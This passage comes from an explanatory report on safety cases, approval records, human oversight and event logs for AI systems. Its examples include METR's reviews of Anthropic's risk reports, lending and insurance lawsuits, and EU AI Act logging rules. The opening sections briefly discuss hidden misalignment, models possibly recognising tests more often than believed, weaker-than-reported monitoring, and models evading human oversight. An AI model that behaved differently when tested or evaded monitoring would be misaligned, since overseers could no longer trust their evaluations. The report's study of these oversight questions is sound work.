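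One of the eight is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not detected is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It says that each line on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is valid to the extent that they are independent. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, all four would cut them by a factor of 81 if they were independent, but the reduction might be little more than a factor of three if they shared a blind spot. Anthropic acknowledges a possible blind spot in that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

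METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

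Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and a reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would have produced it either way.

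This makes METR's agreement much less useful to Anthropic than it first appears. The conclusion depends on limited capabilities, so it may not hold for the models Anthropic has released since July. Anthropic could cite the review as evidence that an outside group shared its view of the July models, but a claimant could cite it to show that Anthropic knew by October at the latest that outside experts considered its methods inadequate.

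Some examples that appeared only in the internal version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, for instance if they would help an attacker. But if the public argument looks stronger than the full one, opposing lawyers are likely to ask for the withheld material.

### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

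In September 2026, after a run of incidents with its models, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

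OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI mainly tries to contain the model. When staff use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour. After release, OpenAI also has to prevent misuse by customers.

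Separate reviews make sense because the argument for each stage depends on different facts. For example, evidence that a model cannot escape a closed research environment does not justify giving it to millions of people. Writing the safety case before the decision also avoids one weakness of the Nimrod case, which was written after the aircraft had flown for decades.

The November post is evidence that OpenAI has a procedure, but after an accident an investigator would need the completed safety case for the model involved. That case would have to show what the company knew about the model, which objections it received and whether it changed anything as a result. The record of who approved the release is a separate document, and the evidence the approver saw should include the safety case.

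### Outside review and self-assessment

A company knows its own system best, and its assessment can be strong evidence when the company admits something unflattering. But the company also benefits from a favourable conclusion. An outside reviewer can correct for that if the reviewer has enough access to find problems and enough freedom to report them. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but this did not prevent the crash that killed its crew.

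METR's work for Anthropic shows how much outside reviews can vary. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests during ten working days of access. METR was not paid for this work, and it signed off on the final summary after Anthropic had the chance to edit it. The result is best read as an expert opinion on the company's data, with a few independent checks.

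METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement with Anthropic makes METR's conclusion about the overall risk more credible.

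But the public could check little of the reasoning behind that assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. In a dispute, a court can use such a table to identify documents to request.

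Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid.

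Companies are starting to write rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside groups, including METR, that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. OpenAI has also announced support for AB 1405, a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

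Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but could judge their reasoning for themselves. Her argument applies equally to the lender. If an outside statistician writes only that the model is fair, the supervisor has little to go on except the statistician's reputation. If the statistician also publishes the method and gives the supervisor the anonymised loan data, the supervisor can repeat the test.

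### When a published framework becomes a promise

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. Violating the framework carries the same maximum penalty as failing to publish one, and the state does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. The attorney general would need to compare the framework in force on a given date with records of what the company did. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot weaken a commitment it has already broken without disclosing the change.

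This gives developers a reason to promise less in the document that the law enforces. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match SB 53 and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work and includes practices that go beyond the law. The newer framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades human oversight.

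Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over it between the campaigner Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin called the framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use, while Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right, because a company facing new risks may need to change its methods quickly, and outsiders cannot hold it to a commitment it kept out of the binding document.

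A company that moves a promise to a voluntary policy can still face legal trouble for breaking it. The FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive statement, and shareholders might argue that it misled them. In a negligence case, an American court will not usually treat a company's own policy as the legal standard of care, but a jury may well hear that the company ignored it.

The wording of public statements matters too. Nobody can easily prove that OpenAI failed to follow an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI also said that a central system could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An investigator could check that statement against the logs of a real emergency or a drill, which makes it both better evidence of care and easier to disprove. The same applies to the lender, which should publish a promise to compare refusals by age every month only if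 it already produces those reports and someone has the authority to act on them.

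## Records of who approved the system and why

An approval record shows who read the safety case before the release and who had the authority to refuse approval. Even a convincing safety case does not show this by itself. An email reading "fine by me, go ahead" is a minimal approval record, with little more than a name and a date. To be useful in a dispute, a record also needs the exact version, the evidence the approver saw, the known defects, the alternatives rejected, any dissent, the conditions of approval and an expiry date.

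The list of evidence protects a manager whose engineers never passed on a bad result, and makes it very hard for a manager who did receive the result to claim not to have known about it. The expiry date forces someone to review the decision, so that a three-month trial does not become permanent unnoticed.

### The lender's approval record

The lender's credit committee chose design B over design A on 11 February. The invented record below adds a third option, design C, which the committee turned down.

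| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.0 (design B), for personal loans with a cut-off score of 600 |
| Evidence seen | Signed test report on designs A, B and C; the safety case |
| Known defects | Among past borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 11% of the over-60s and 9% of younger people. The sample is too small to rule out a gap above the three-point limit. There is no separate figure for the over-70s. |
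| Alternatives rejected | A would have refused 15% of the over-60s who repaid. C would have refused 10%, but would miss four more defaults per 1,000 loans than B, at a cost of about €320,000 a year. |
| Dissent | The head of customer complaints preferred C and thought the sample too small. The committee agreed about the sample and added the March test. |
| Conditions | Compare refusals by age every month. Test the over-70s separately by 31 March. Return to the committee if the gap exceeds three points. |
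| Name | J. Novak, chief risk officer |
| Date | 11 February |
| Expiry | 31 August, or earlier if the model or a data supplier changes |

### How the record would fare in court

If the 62-year-old claimed that the lender meant to penalise older people, the committee's choice of B over A would be excellent evidence for the lender.

A disparate-impact claim is harder to answer because it does not depend on intent and can succeed if the system could have been designed to discriminate less, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group. The applicant can use the record as evidence of a less discriminatory design and its cost. Suppose 3,000 people over 60 who would repay their loans apply each year. Design C would accept 30 more of them, so the applicant's lawyer could tell the court that the lender would not pay about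 €10,700 to avoid wrongly refusing one older customer.

The lender has a decent reply. Moving from A to B added three defaults per 1,000 loans, which cost it about €240,000 a year, or €2,000 for each of the 120 older customers spared a wrongful refusal. It could also argue that B and C differ by only 19 people in a sample of 1,900, which might be chance. A court could accept this or decide that the lender should have paid for C as well.

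Leaving C out of the record would not have made the lender much safer. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that several models can usually predict equally well, so when one has a disparate impact, there is almost always a less discriminatory one that performs as well. The applicant's expert could probably build one, and the lender would then look as if it had never searched for it.

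There is less agreement on how much accuracy a lender must give up for a less discriminatory model. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored the lending platform Upstart for discrimination, reported an impasse over how to judge whether such a model would reasonably meet Upstart's business needs. A lender would do well to record how much accuracy it is willing to give up before it sees the candidate models.

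The conditions of the approval could do the most harm to the lender's defence. If nobody tested the model on over-70s by 31 March, the applicant's lawyer can show that the committee knew this evidence was missing and failed to get it. The approval also expired on 9 June, when version 3.1 went live with a new data supplier. Without a fresh approval, the lender was using an unauthorised model from that date, which would affect every later refusal but not one made in March.

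In the United States, the federal part of this argument is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its main rule on equal credit, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change on 29 October. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A lender that stopped recording disparities because of the federal change would be taking a considerable risk.

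### Approvals, waivers and attestations

The February record covers one decision, but a model in use needs many smaller ones. Ojewale and colleagues, whose proposed ledger combines technical events with human decisions, divide the human ones into three types:

- An **approval** authorises something, such as using a data set, releasing a version or offering it to more customers.
- A **risk waiver** allows a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or a limited use.
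- An **attestation** is a statement that something is true, for instance that the testing is complete or that a licence covers the data.

Suppose the lender normally runs a new version alongside the old one for two weeks, but in June its contract with the old data supplier is about to end. The chief risk officer signs a waiver that cuts the trial to four days. The head of data attests that the new supplier labels pensions as income, and the committee approves the release. If a pensioner later complains, an investigator can see which of the three decisions went wrong. The head of data should attach the test of 5 June to the attestation, because its reliability depends on that check.

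Each event in Ojewale and colleagues' scheme includes the decision's owner, the reasons, the versions it applies to, any constraints and links to supporting documents. The scheme has no separate fields for dissent or rejected alternatives, and a company should add both. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest that the rules for high-risk uses could require a matching approval before any release. This would make the form harder to forget, but it would not ensure that anyone reads the evidence.

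Waivers deserve the closest attention in a dispute because each is a written admission that the company skipped a safeguard. One waiver with a good reason does little damage. But if a lender requires a two-week trial and has renewed the same four-day exception six times, it has in effect abolished the trial without deciding to.

### The internal audit method of Raji and colleagues

Much of this practice draws on Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, whose authors include several of the designers of model cards. They proposed that companies audit their own AI systems before release, in five stages:

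1. **Scoping:** the auditors review the intended use and who might be harmed.
2. **Mapping:** they record who worked on the system and what each person contributed, and start listing ways it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that should exist by then, such as model cards and datasheets.
4. **Testing:** they try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks.
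5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan to fix the problems.

The ideas are older than AI. American medical device makers must keep a design history file to show that they followed the required steps. Raji and colleagues proposed a similar file for algorithms, from which a reader could reconstruct the key decisions. They also borrowed from aviation, where engineers list possible failures before they build.

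Two invented projects show how the audit could affect an approval. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Only about 22% of the people in its data set are over 46, and the auditors worry that it will work less well for some groups. The company could approve it after retraining the model on more varied faces and turning the feature off by default. The company might delay or cancel the other project, a tool that screens families for child abuse, because a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. An audit is much stronger evidence if it could have led the company to reject the system.

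Raji and colleagues do not specify how small a gap between groups must be for a company to accept it. They also allow auditors to require a team to write missing documents afterwards. These documents are useful for the next release, but they need their true dates. If the lender wrote up its February reasoning in October and dated the document February, it would look like forgery, even if the lender was honestly trying to tidy its files.

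### Whether a person really checked the decision

Companies often answer criticism of an AI system by pointing out that a human made the final decision. A signature under each decision proves only that someone was present, so it isn't enough to show that they checked anything. In the EU, human involvement can also affect which rules apply, because data protection law restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them.

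Review times are a better guide. If a loan officer at one of the small banks signs off 240 refusals in six hours, the officer spends an average of 90 seconds on each. That may be enough when the applicant has no income, but not when the officer has to work out whether a transfer is a pension. The bank should compare times for easy and difficult cases, and record whether the officer opened the supporting documents. Long times can be misleading because people leave files open during lunch.

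The override rate is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change. A low rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking, so the bank needs to know how often the model is wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the model's proposed refusals were mistakes, while officers overturned only 0.1%. Even if every reversal was right, the officers caught about one mistake in 50. The bank could also add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the officers catch.

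In another of Ojewale and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes, and some patients with abnormal test results then get late follow-up. The doctors were supposed to edit every draft. To find out what went wrong, the hospital needs to know how often they accepted drafts almost unchanged.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, raises this problem on a large scale. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The families of Lokken and another patient sued in 2023. They allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel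 Discovery* (2026). The program estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of earlier ones. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

The most revealing evidence so far is a management target. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026) writes that internal documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Individual stays could vary more if the target applied to an average, but a reviewer who often disagreed with the program would still have missed it. A company that sets such a target will struggle to argue that its staff were free to overrule the program, even if many of them signed off on the decisions.

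The lawsuit's best-known figure is weaker. The plaintiffs say that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, which some reports call the program's error rate, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that is 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the people who appealed probably had better cases than most. The figure does not show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Managers should still have responded to it by examining a random sample of them, and any record of whether they did would be important evidence.

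In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of seven disputed categories, in whole or in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that the order covers the program's goals, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment, and who took part in the design. UnitedHealth asked for another month because the records spanned nearly a decade, and got it, Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court has not decided whether the denials were lawful.

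Another insurer, Cigna, faces a suit over a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim per second. If the records confirm that pace, Cigna would have to defend the rule that sorted the claims, because its doctors could not have read the medical files that quickly.

### Two credit investigations with different results

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder said something similar had happened to him and his wife. New York's financial regulator soon opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions.

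The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. The regulator reviewed several thousand pages of records and analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. The bank that issued the card had a programme for checking its lending policy and model for discrimination. It could also identify the factors behind its decision on every person who had complained to the regulator, such as their credit score, debts or missed payments. Many of the couples in these complaints shared their finances but had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

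The statistical analysis probably mattered most, but the regulator could run it only because the bank had kept the data. Because the analysis compared people with equivalent credit characteristics, it could not detect unfairness in the credit scores themselves, and the regulator stressed that unequal access to credit remained a wider problem. It also criticised the bank for rushing to meet a launch date and for making customers wait six months to appeal. Good internal records helped the bank with the regulator in 2021, but they had not helped it answer criticism on Twitter in 2019, when the entrepreneur complained and customer service could not explain the difference in limits.

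The student lender Earnest kept much weaker records, according to allegations in its July 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact and did not control how staff overrode them. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or the credit committee to approve any exception, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approvals and interest rates. For example, an applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a better rate than the score justified. Earnest allegedly had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice of recording them.

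Instead, the investigators found internal messages in which underwriters discussed their own biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments. Those messages were the only surviving evidence of why Earnest had treated two similar applicants differently, which is a bad position for any company. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model to replicate some of those earlier decisions, so undocumented human judgments may have become part of the software.

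Earnest had one good written rule. Its compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the fair lending policy, which is an attestation in Ojewale and colleagues' terms. According to the attorney general, the officer never received one, which suggests that nobody was enforcing the rule. Because the rule existed, the attorney general could allege that Earnest had recognised the need for a safeguard and ignored it, rather than only that it lacked one.

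Earnest denies the allegations, and no court tested them. The settlement requires it to:

- appoint a team, with a named chair, to oversee its algorithms
- let staff report concerns about bias without repercussions
- test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee
- list the dates on which each model was in use
- document every decision, including human overrides.

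### The board's duty of oversight in Delaware

Approval records usually stop at a committee or a senior manager, but shareholders may want to know what the board did. Potter (2026) explains in *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* that they can bring a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf because the company is the injured party. Any money they recover goes to the company.

Delaware's duty of oversight comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal and safety risks to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. To prove a breach, shareholders must show that the directors set up no such system at all or consciously failed to use it. Bad judgment is not enough, and most of these claims fail.

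In 2019, Delaware's supreme court let one such lawsuit, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries. Three people had died after eating the company's ice cream, which was contaminated with listeria. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the minutes contained no sign that they had told the board. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and government inspections, but the court replied that these did not show any effort by the board itself.

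Minutes matter because shareholders have to make detailed allegations before they can get disclosure. They rely on the company's books and records, which since 2025 have mostly meant formal board papers. If a subject never appears in those papers, the court can infer at this stage that the board never discussed it. A lender depends on its scoring model about as much as Blue Bell depended on safe ice cream, so its directors should be able to show that they discussed the model regularly.

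A board minute that reads "The board noted the AI report" would be weak evidence of oversight. A much stronger minute would record that the directors saw the May figures, asked why there was still no result for the over-70s, and told the chief risk officer to report back by 30 June. The June minutes then have to include an answer, because if the board received a warning and didn't follow it up, that could support the claim that it consciously ignored the risk.

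A decision to end an audit or investigation also needs a record. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the derivative suit against UnitedHealth's directors and executives alleges, among other things, that the company shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing. The suit is not about AI, but the same need for records applies. There can be good reasons to end an audit, but they are hard to prove years later if nobody wrote them down.

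### Whether approval forms only spread the blame

People who fill in approval forms often suspect that the forms exist to protect their managers. If eight people sign, each can assume that somebody else read the test report, and each can later blame the other seven. QinetiQ supported the sign-off of the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports behind it. Raji and colleagues warn that checklists can become box-ticking and that internal audits can turn into reputation management, because the auditors work for the company they audit.

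The evidence that such forms improve decisions is thin. Raji and colleagues credit auditable processes with much of the improvement in aviation safety, but outside inspectors also oversee airlines and manufacturers. Nobody yet knows whether the prospect of an audit changes how people behave, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments to find out.

A company can still design its forms to reduce the problem. One person should be responsible for the decision and have the power to refuse, while the others sign only for the part they checked. Raji and colleagues recommend avoiding yes-or-no questions. "How did you test for differences by age?" is much harder to answer without having tested than "Did you test for bias?" The company can also count how many of its last 50 requests the approvers refused, delayed or changed, and if there were none, the critics are probably right about that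 company.

The lender's February record would meet this standard fairly well because an objection from the head of customer complaints led the lender to require an extra test, but the record would be much weaker evidence if nobody ran the test.

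## Event logs and the reconstruction of a decision

The lender's approval record shows who put version 3.0 of the scoring model into use. To see what the model did with the 62-year-old's application in March, the lender needs the event log. Engineers often set up logs to diagnose crashes and slowdowns, so a log may contain thousands of response times and error messages but no applicants' scores.

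### What the AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help the provider and the authorities notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and deployers monitor it in use.

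Answering a complaint about one decision isn't on that list. A provider could argue that daily refusal rates and error reports are enough, although they would be useless to a rejected applicant. A supervisor could reply that Article 12 also calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that the purpose of a credit-scoring model is to make individual decisions. The supervisor probably has the better argument, but the text is not explicit enough to settle the question.

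The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a police watch list. At a minimum, these systems must be able to log:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input, such as a face image, that led to a match
- the people who checked the result.

The last item matters because Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the police stopped the wrong man, his lawyer could use this log to find the image and the two people who confirmed the match. But the log doesn't have to include the software version, the similarity score or the threshold for a match, so the lawyer might never learn whether the software made a rare error or the police set the threshold too low. The system also doesn't have to log faces that didn't match. That protects passers-by,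 but it means nobody can use the log to count how often the system missed a person on the list.

Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the system-generated logs under their control, normally for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and serious incidents.

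These articles don't specify a log format, how accurate the clock must be or how to protect a log from alteration. They also don't require a provider and a deployer to use the same reference number for the same decision. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is meant to supply more detail. It was still a draft in 2025, and following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

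### The log of the lender's refusal

An investigator needs nine kinds of information to reconstruct a decision. The table gives invented entries for the lender's refusal and, for comparison, shows what a bank would log for a chatbot that answers mortgage questions.

| Field | The lender's log | A mortgage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 17 March, 14:03:12, Central European Time | When the customer asked and when the answer appeared |
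| **Identity** | Application 20417; loan officer L-22 | The customer's session and any employee who stepped in |
| **Input** | Application form: €8,000 over four years, monthly income of €1,900 | The full conversation |
| **Model and prompt version** | Model 3.0, no prompt | The exact model and prompt template |
| **Settings** | Cut-off score of 600 | Temperature, length limit and filters |
| **Retrieved documents** | 24 months of bank transactions | The text of the rates and eligibility rules |
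| **Tool calls** | Request to the data supplier at 14:03:10, answered in full; income calculator returned 4 unbroken months | Each request to another program, with the reply |
| **Output** | Score of 588, refuse | The exact answer on the customer's screen |
| **Human action** | L-22 confirmed the refusal at 14:04:05 without opening the transactions | Whether an employee read or corrected the answer |

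The score of 588 is below the cut-off of 600, so the lender applied its rule correctly. Version 3.0 was the version the credit committee had approved. The entry of four months of unbroken income is surprising because the applicant had worked for decades, but the bank transactions explain it. The last salary arrived at the end of October and the first pension payment in mid-December. No income arrived in November, so the calculator restarted its count.

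The committee had chosen this design because it counts pensions as income, and it did count this applicant's pension. Nobody had thought about the gap between the last salary and the first pension payment. The lender can now load its saved copy of version 3.0, change the four months to 24 and leave everything else unchanged. If the score rises to 631, the lender knows that the gap caused the refusal. It can then search its log for other applicants with a short break before their first pension payment, who may account for some of the pattern the newspaper found.

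This result is awkward for the lender because it confirms that the model disadvantaged a recently retired person. But it also gives the lender a specific fault to correct and evidence that the model did not use the applicant's age. If even one field were missing, the lender would lose part of that explanation.

| Missing field | Question that the lender could no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Time | Which approval was in force, and which entry in the data supplier's log belongs to this application? |
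| Identity | Whose application was this, and who confirmed the refusal? |
| Input | Did the applicant enter the wrong income on the form? |
| Model version | Did the February tests cover the model that made this decision? |
| Settings | Was 588 really below the cut-off that day? |
| Retrieved documents | Why did the calculator find only four months of income? |
| Tool calls | Did the supplier send incomplete data, or did the lender's own software lose some of it? |
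| Output | What score did the loan officer see? |
| Human action | Did anyone look at the case before the lender refused it? |

The lender could recover some of the missing data from other records. If the log has the time but not the version, the release history should show which version was live. The lender could recalculate a missing score, although this would not prove what appeared on the officer's screen. The bank transactions are much harder to replace because they came from another company, which may since have corrected or deleted them. The lender changed suppliers in June, so by November it might not have a contract that lets it request them. If storage is limited, a company should first save whatever it can't get again.

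Identifying who took an action is more complicated with AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. If ten agents share one login, the log will show what they did but not which agent did it. A report on AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (July 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents.

### Why rerunning a language model may give a different answer

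The lender can rerun its scoring model because the same version and inputs produce the same score. A language model usually chooses each word or part of a word at random from a list of likely ones. If the chatbot's answer was 100 words long and each word had a 90% chance of being chosen, the chance of getting exactly the same answer again would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, the answer can change. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server often processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost tied, the rounding difference can decide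 which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

The supplier may also have updated or retired the model, and the chatbot may look up today's mortgage rates instead of those from the day of the complaint.

The bank should therefore store the chatbot's answer word for word, along with the complete text it sent to the model, including the standing instructions, the earlier messages and the passages the chatbot had looked up. A link to the rates page is not enough if the page changes every week. The bank also needs to record the dated version of the model, the settings and the replies from other programs. Some systems let engineers save the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, but the seed reliably reproduces an answer only if the hardware and software also behave identically.

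Reruns can still show how common a fault is. If the bank runs the saved conversation 200 times and the chatbot recommends the unsuitable mortgage in 60 of them, the fault is common and testing should have caught it. If none of the 200 runs produces that recommendation, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to a clean safety record. The bad answer may then have been a rare accident, or the bank may have failed to save something that influenced it. In either case, only the stored answer can prove what the customer was told.

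### Linking the logs of several tools and companies

One decision can leave traces in half a dozen programs. Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail for language models that connects these traces in three layers.

The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that attach to tools the company already uses. When an engineer changes a prompt template, for example, the release software sends an event with the time, the engineer's identity and the new version. Managers enter their approvals and waivers through a separate form.

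The **store** layer adds these events to one log in order. It links each event to the previous one with a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so later changes are detectable.

The **use** layer lets an auditor search the log. Every event has a common set of fields, including identifiers for the model, the data set and the deployment (one installation of the system). An auditor can find every event logged for the mortgage chatbot in the week of a complaint, or compare the settings of two versions. The system can also log who exported which evidence.

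The design reconstructs the state of the system much better than the content of a conversation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy and save space, the shared log contain only hashes and redacted summaries of individual requests, with pointers to fuller logs that have stricter access controls. Their prototype records a hash of each question and answer, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. The bank can use a hash to confirm that a saved answer is the original, but not to recover a deleted answer. It therefore has to keep the fuller log for as long as it might need to answer a complaint.

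Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. A busy system can also produce millions of records, too many to read without good search tools. And employees may reasonably worry that a log of every correction they make will be used to monitor them.

Records are hardest to connect when they belong to different companies. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes. The vendor knows how it trained the assistant to write follow-up instructions and how often the assistant omitted them in tests. The hospital knows when each unit started using the assistant, which templates were active and whether doctors had to review the drafts. If follow-up care is late, neither the vendor nor the hospital can explain the problem without the other's records.

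The small banks would have the same difficulty with the lender's model. Suppose a bank sends an application to the lender's server and gets back a score of 615. The lender would log the inputs, the model version and the score, and the bank would log its cut-off of 640 and the refusal. Each log would look fine to the company that kept it, but an investigator needs both to see that the applicant would have passed at the lender and failed at the bank.

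An investigator can match the two entries easily if the bank sends an application number and the lender returns it with the score. Without that number, the investigator has to match them by time and loan amount, and the two logs may use different time zones. For example, 14:03 Greenwich time is 15:03 in Paris in winter.

Companies may not want to share their raw logs, so Ojewale and colleagues propose that they exchange signed pointers instead. The lender would give the bank a signed reference to the entry in its log, along with the model version and a few other non-confidential details. An auditor could later confirm that the entry exists and is unchanged. The bank should still get a contractual right to the full entry, because the pointer won't help it answer a customer if the lender refuses to open the log.

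### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles, and her injuries were minor. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the same day. It filed its required report on 28 January, and NHTSA opened an investigation that day, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026).

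Waymo also published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) dates to 28 January. According to Waymo, its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. A fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model.

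Few companies could produce such precise figures within five days, and Waymo could do so only because its cars record their own movements in detail. The 6 mph figure is a measurement that an investigator can check against the car's sensor data and video, but the 14 mph figure is an estimate of what an imaginary driver would have done. It depends on assumptions about how quickly that driver reacts and how hard they brake.

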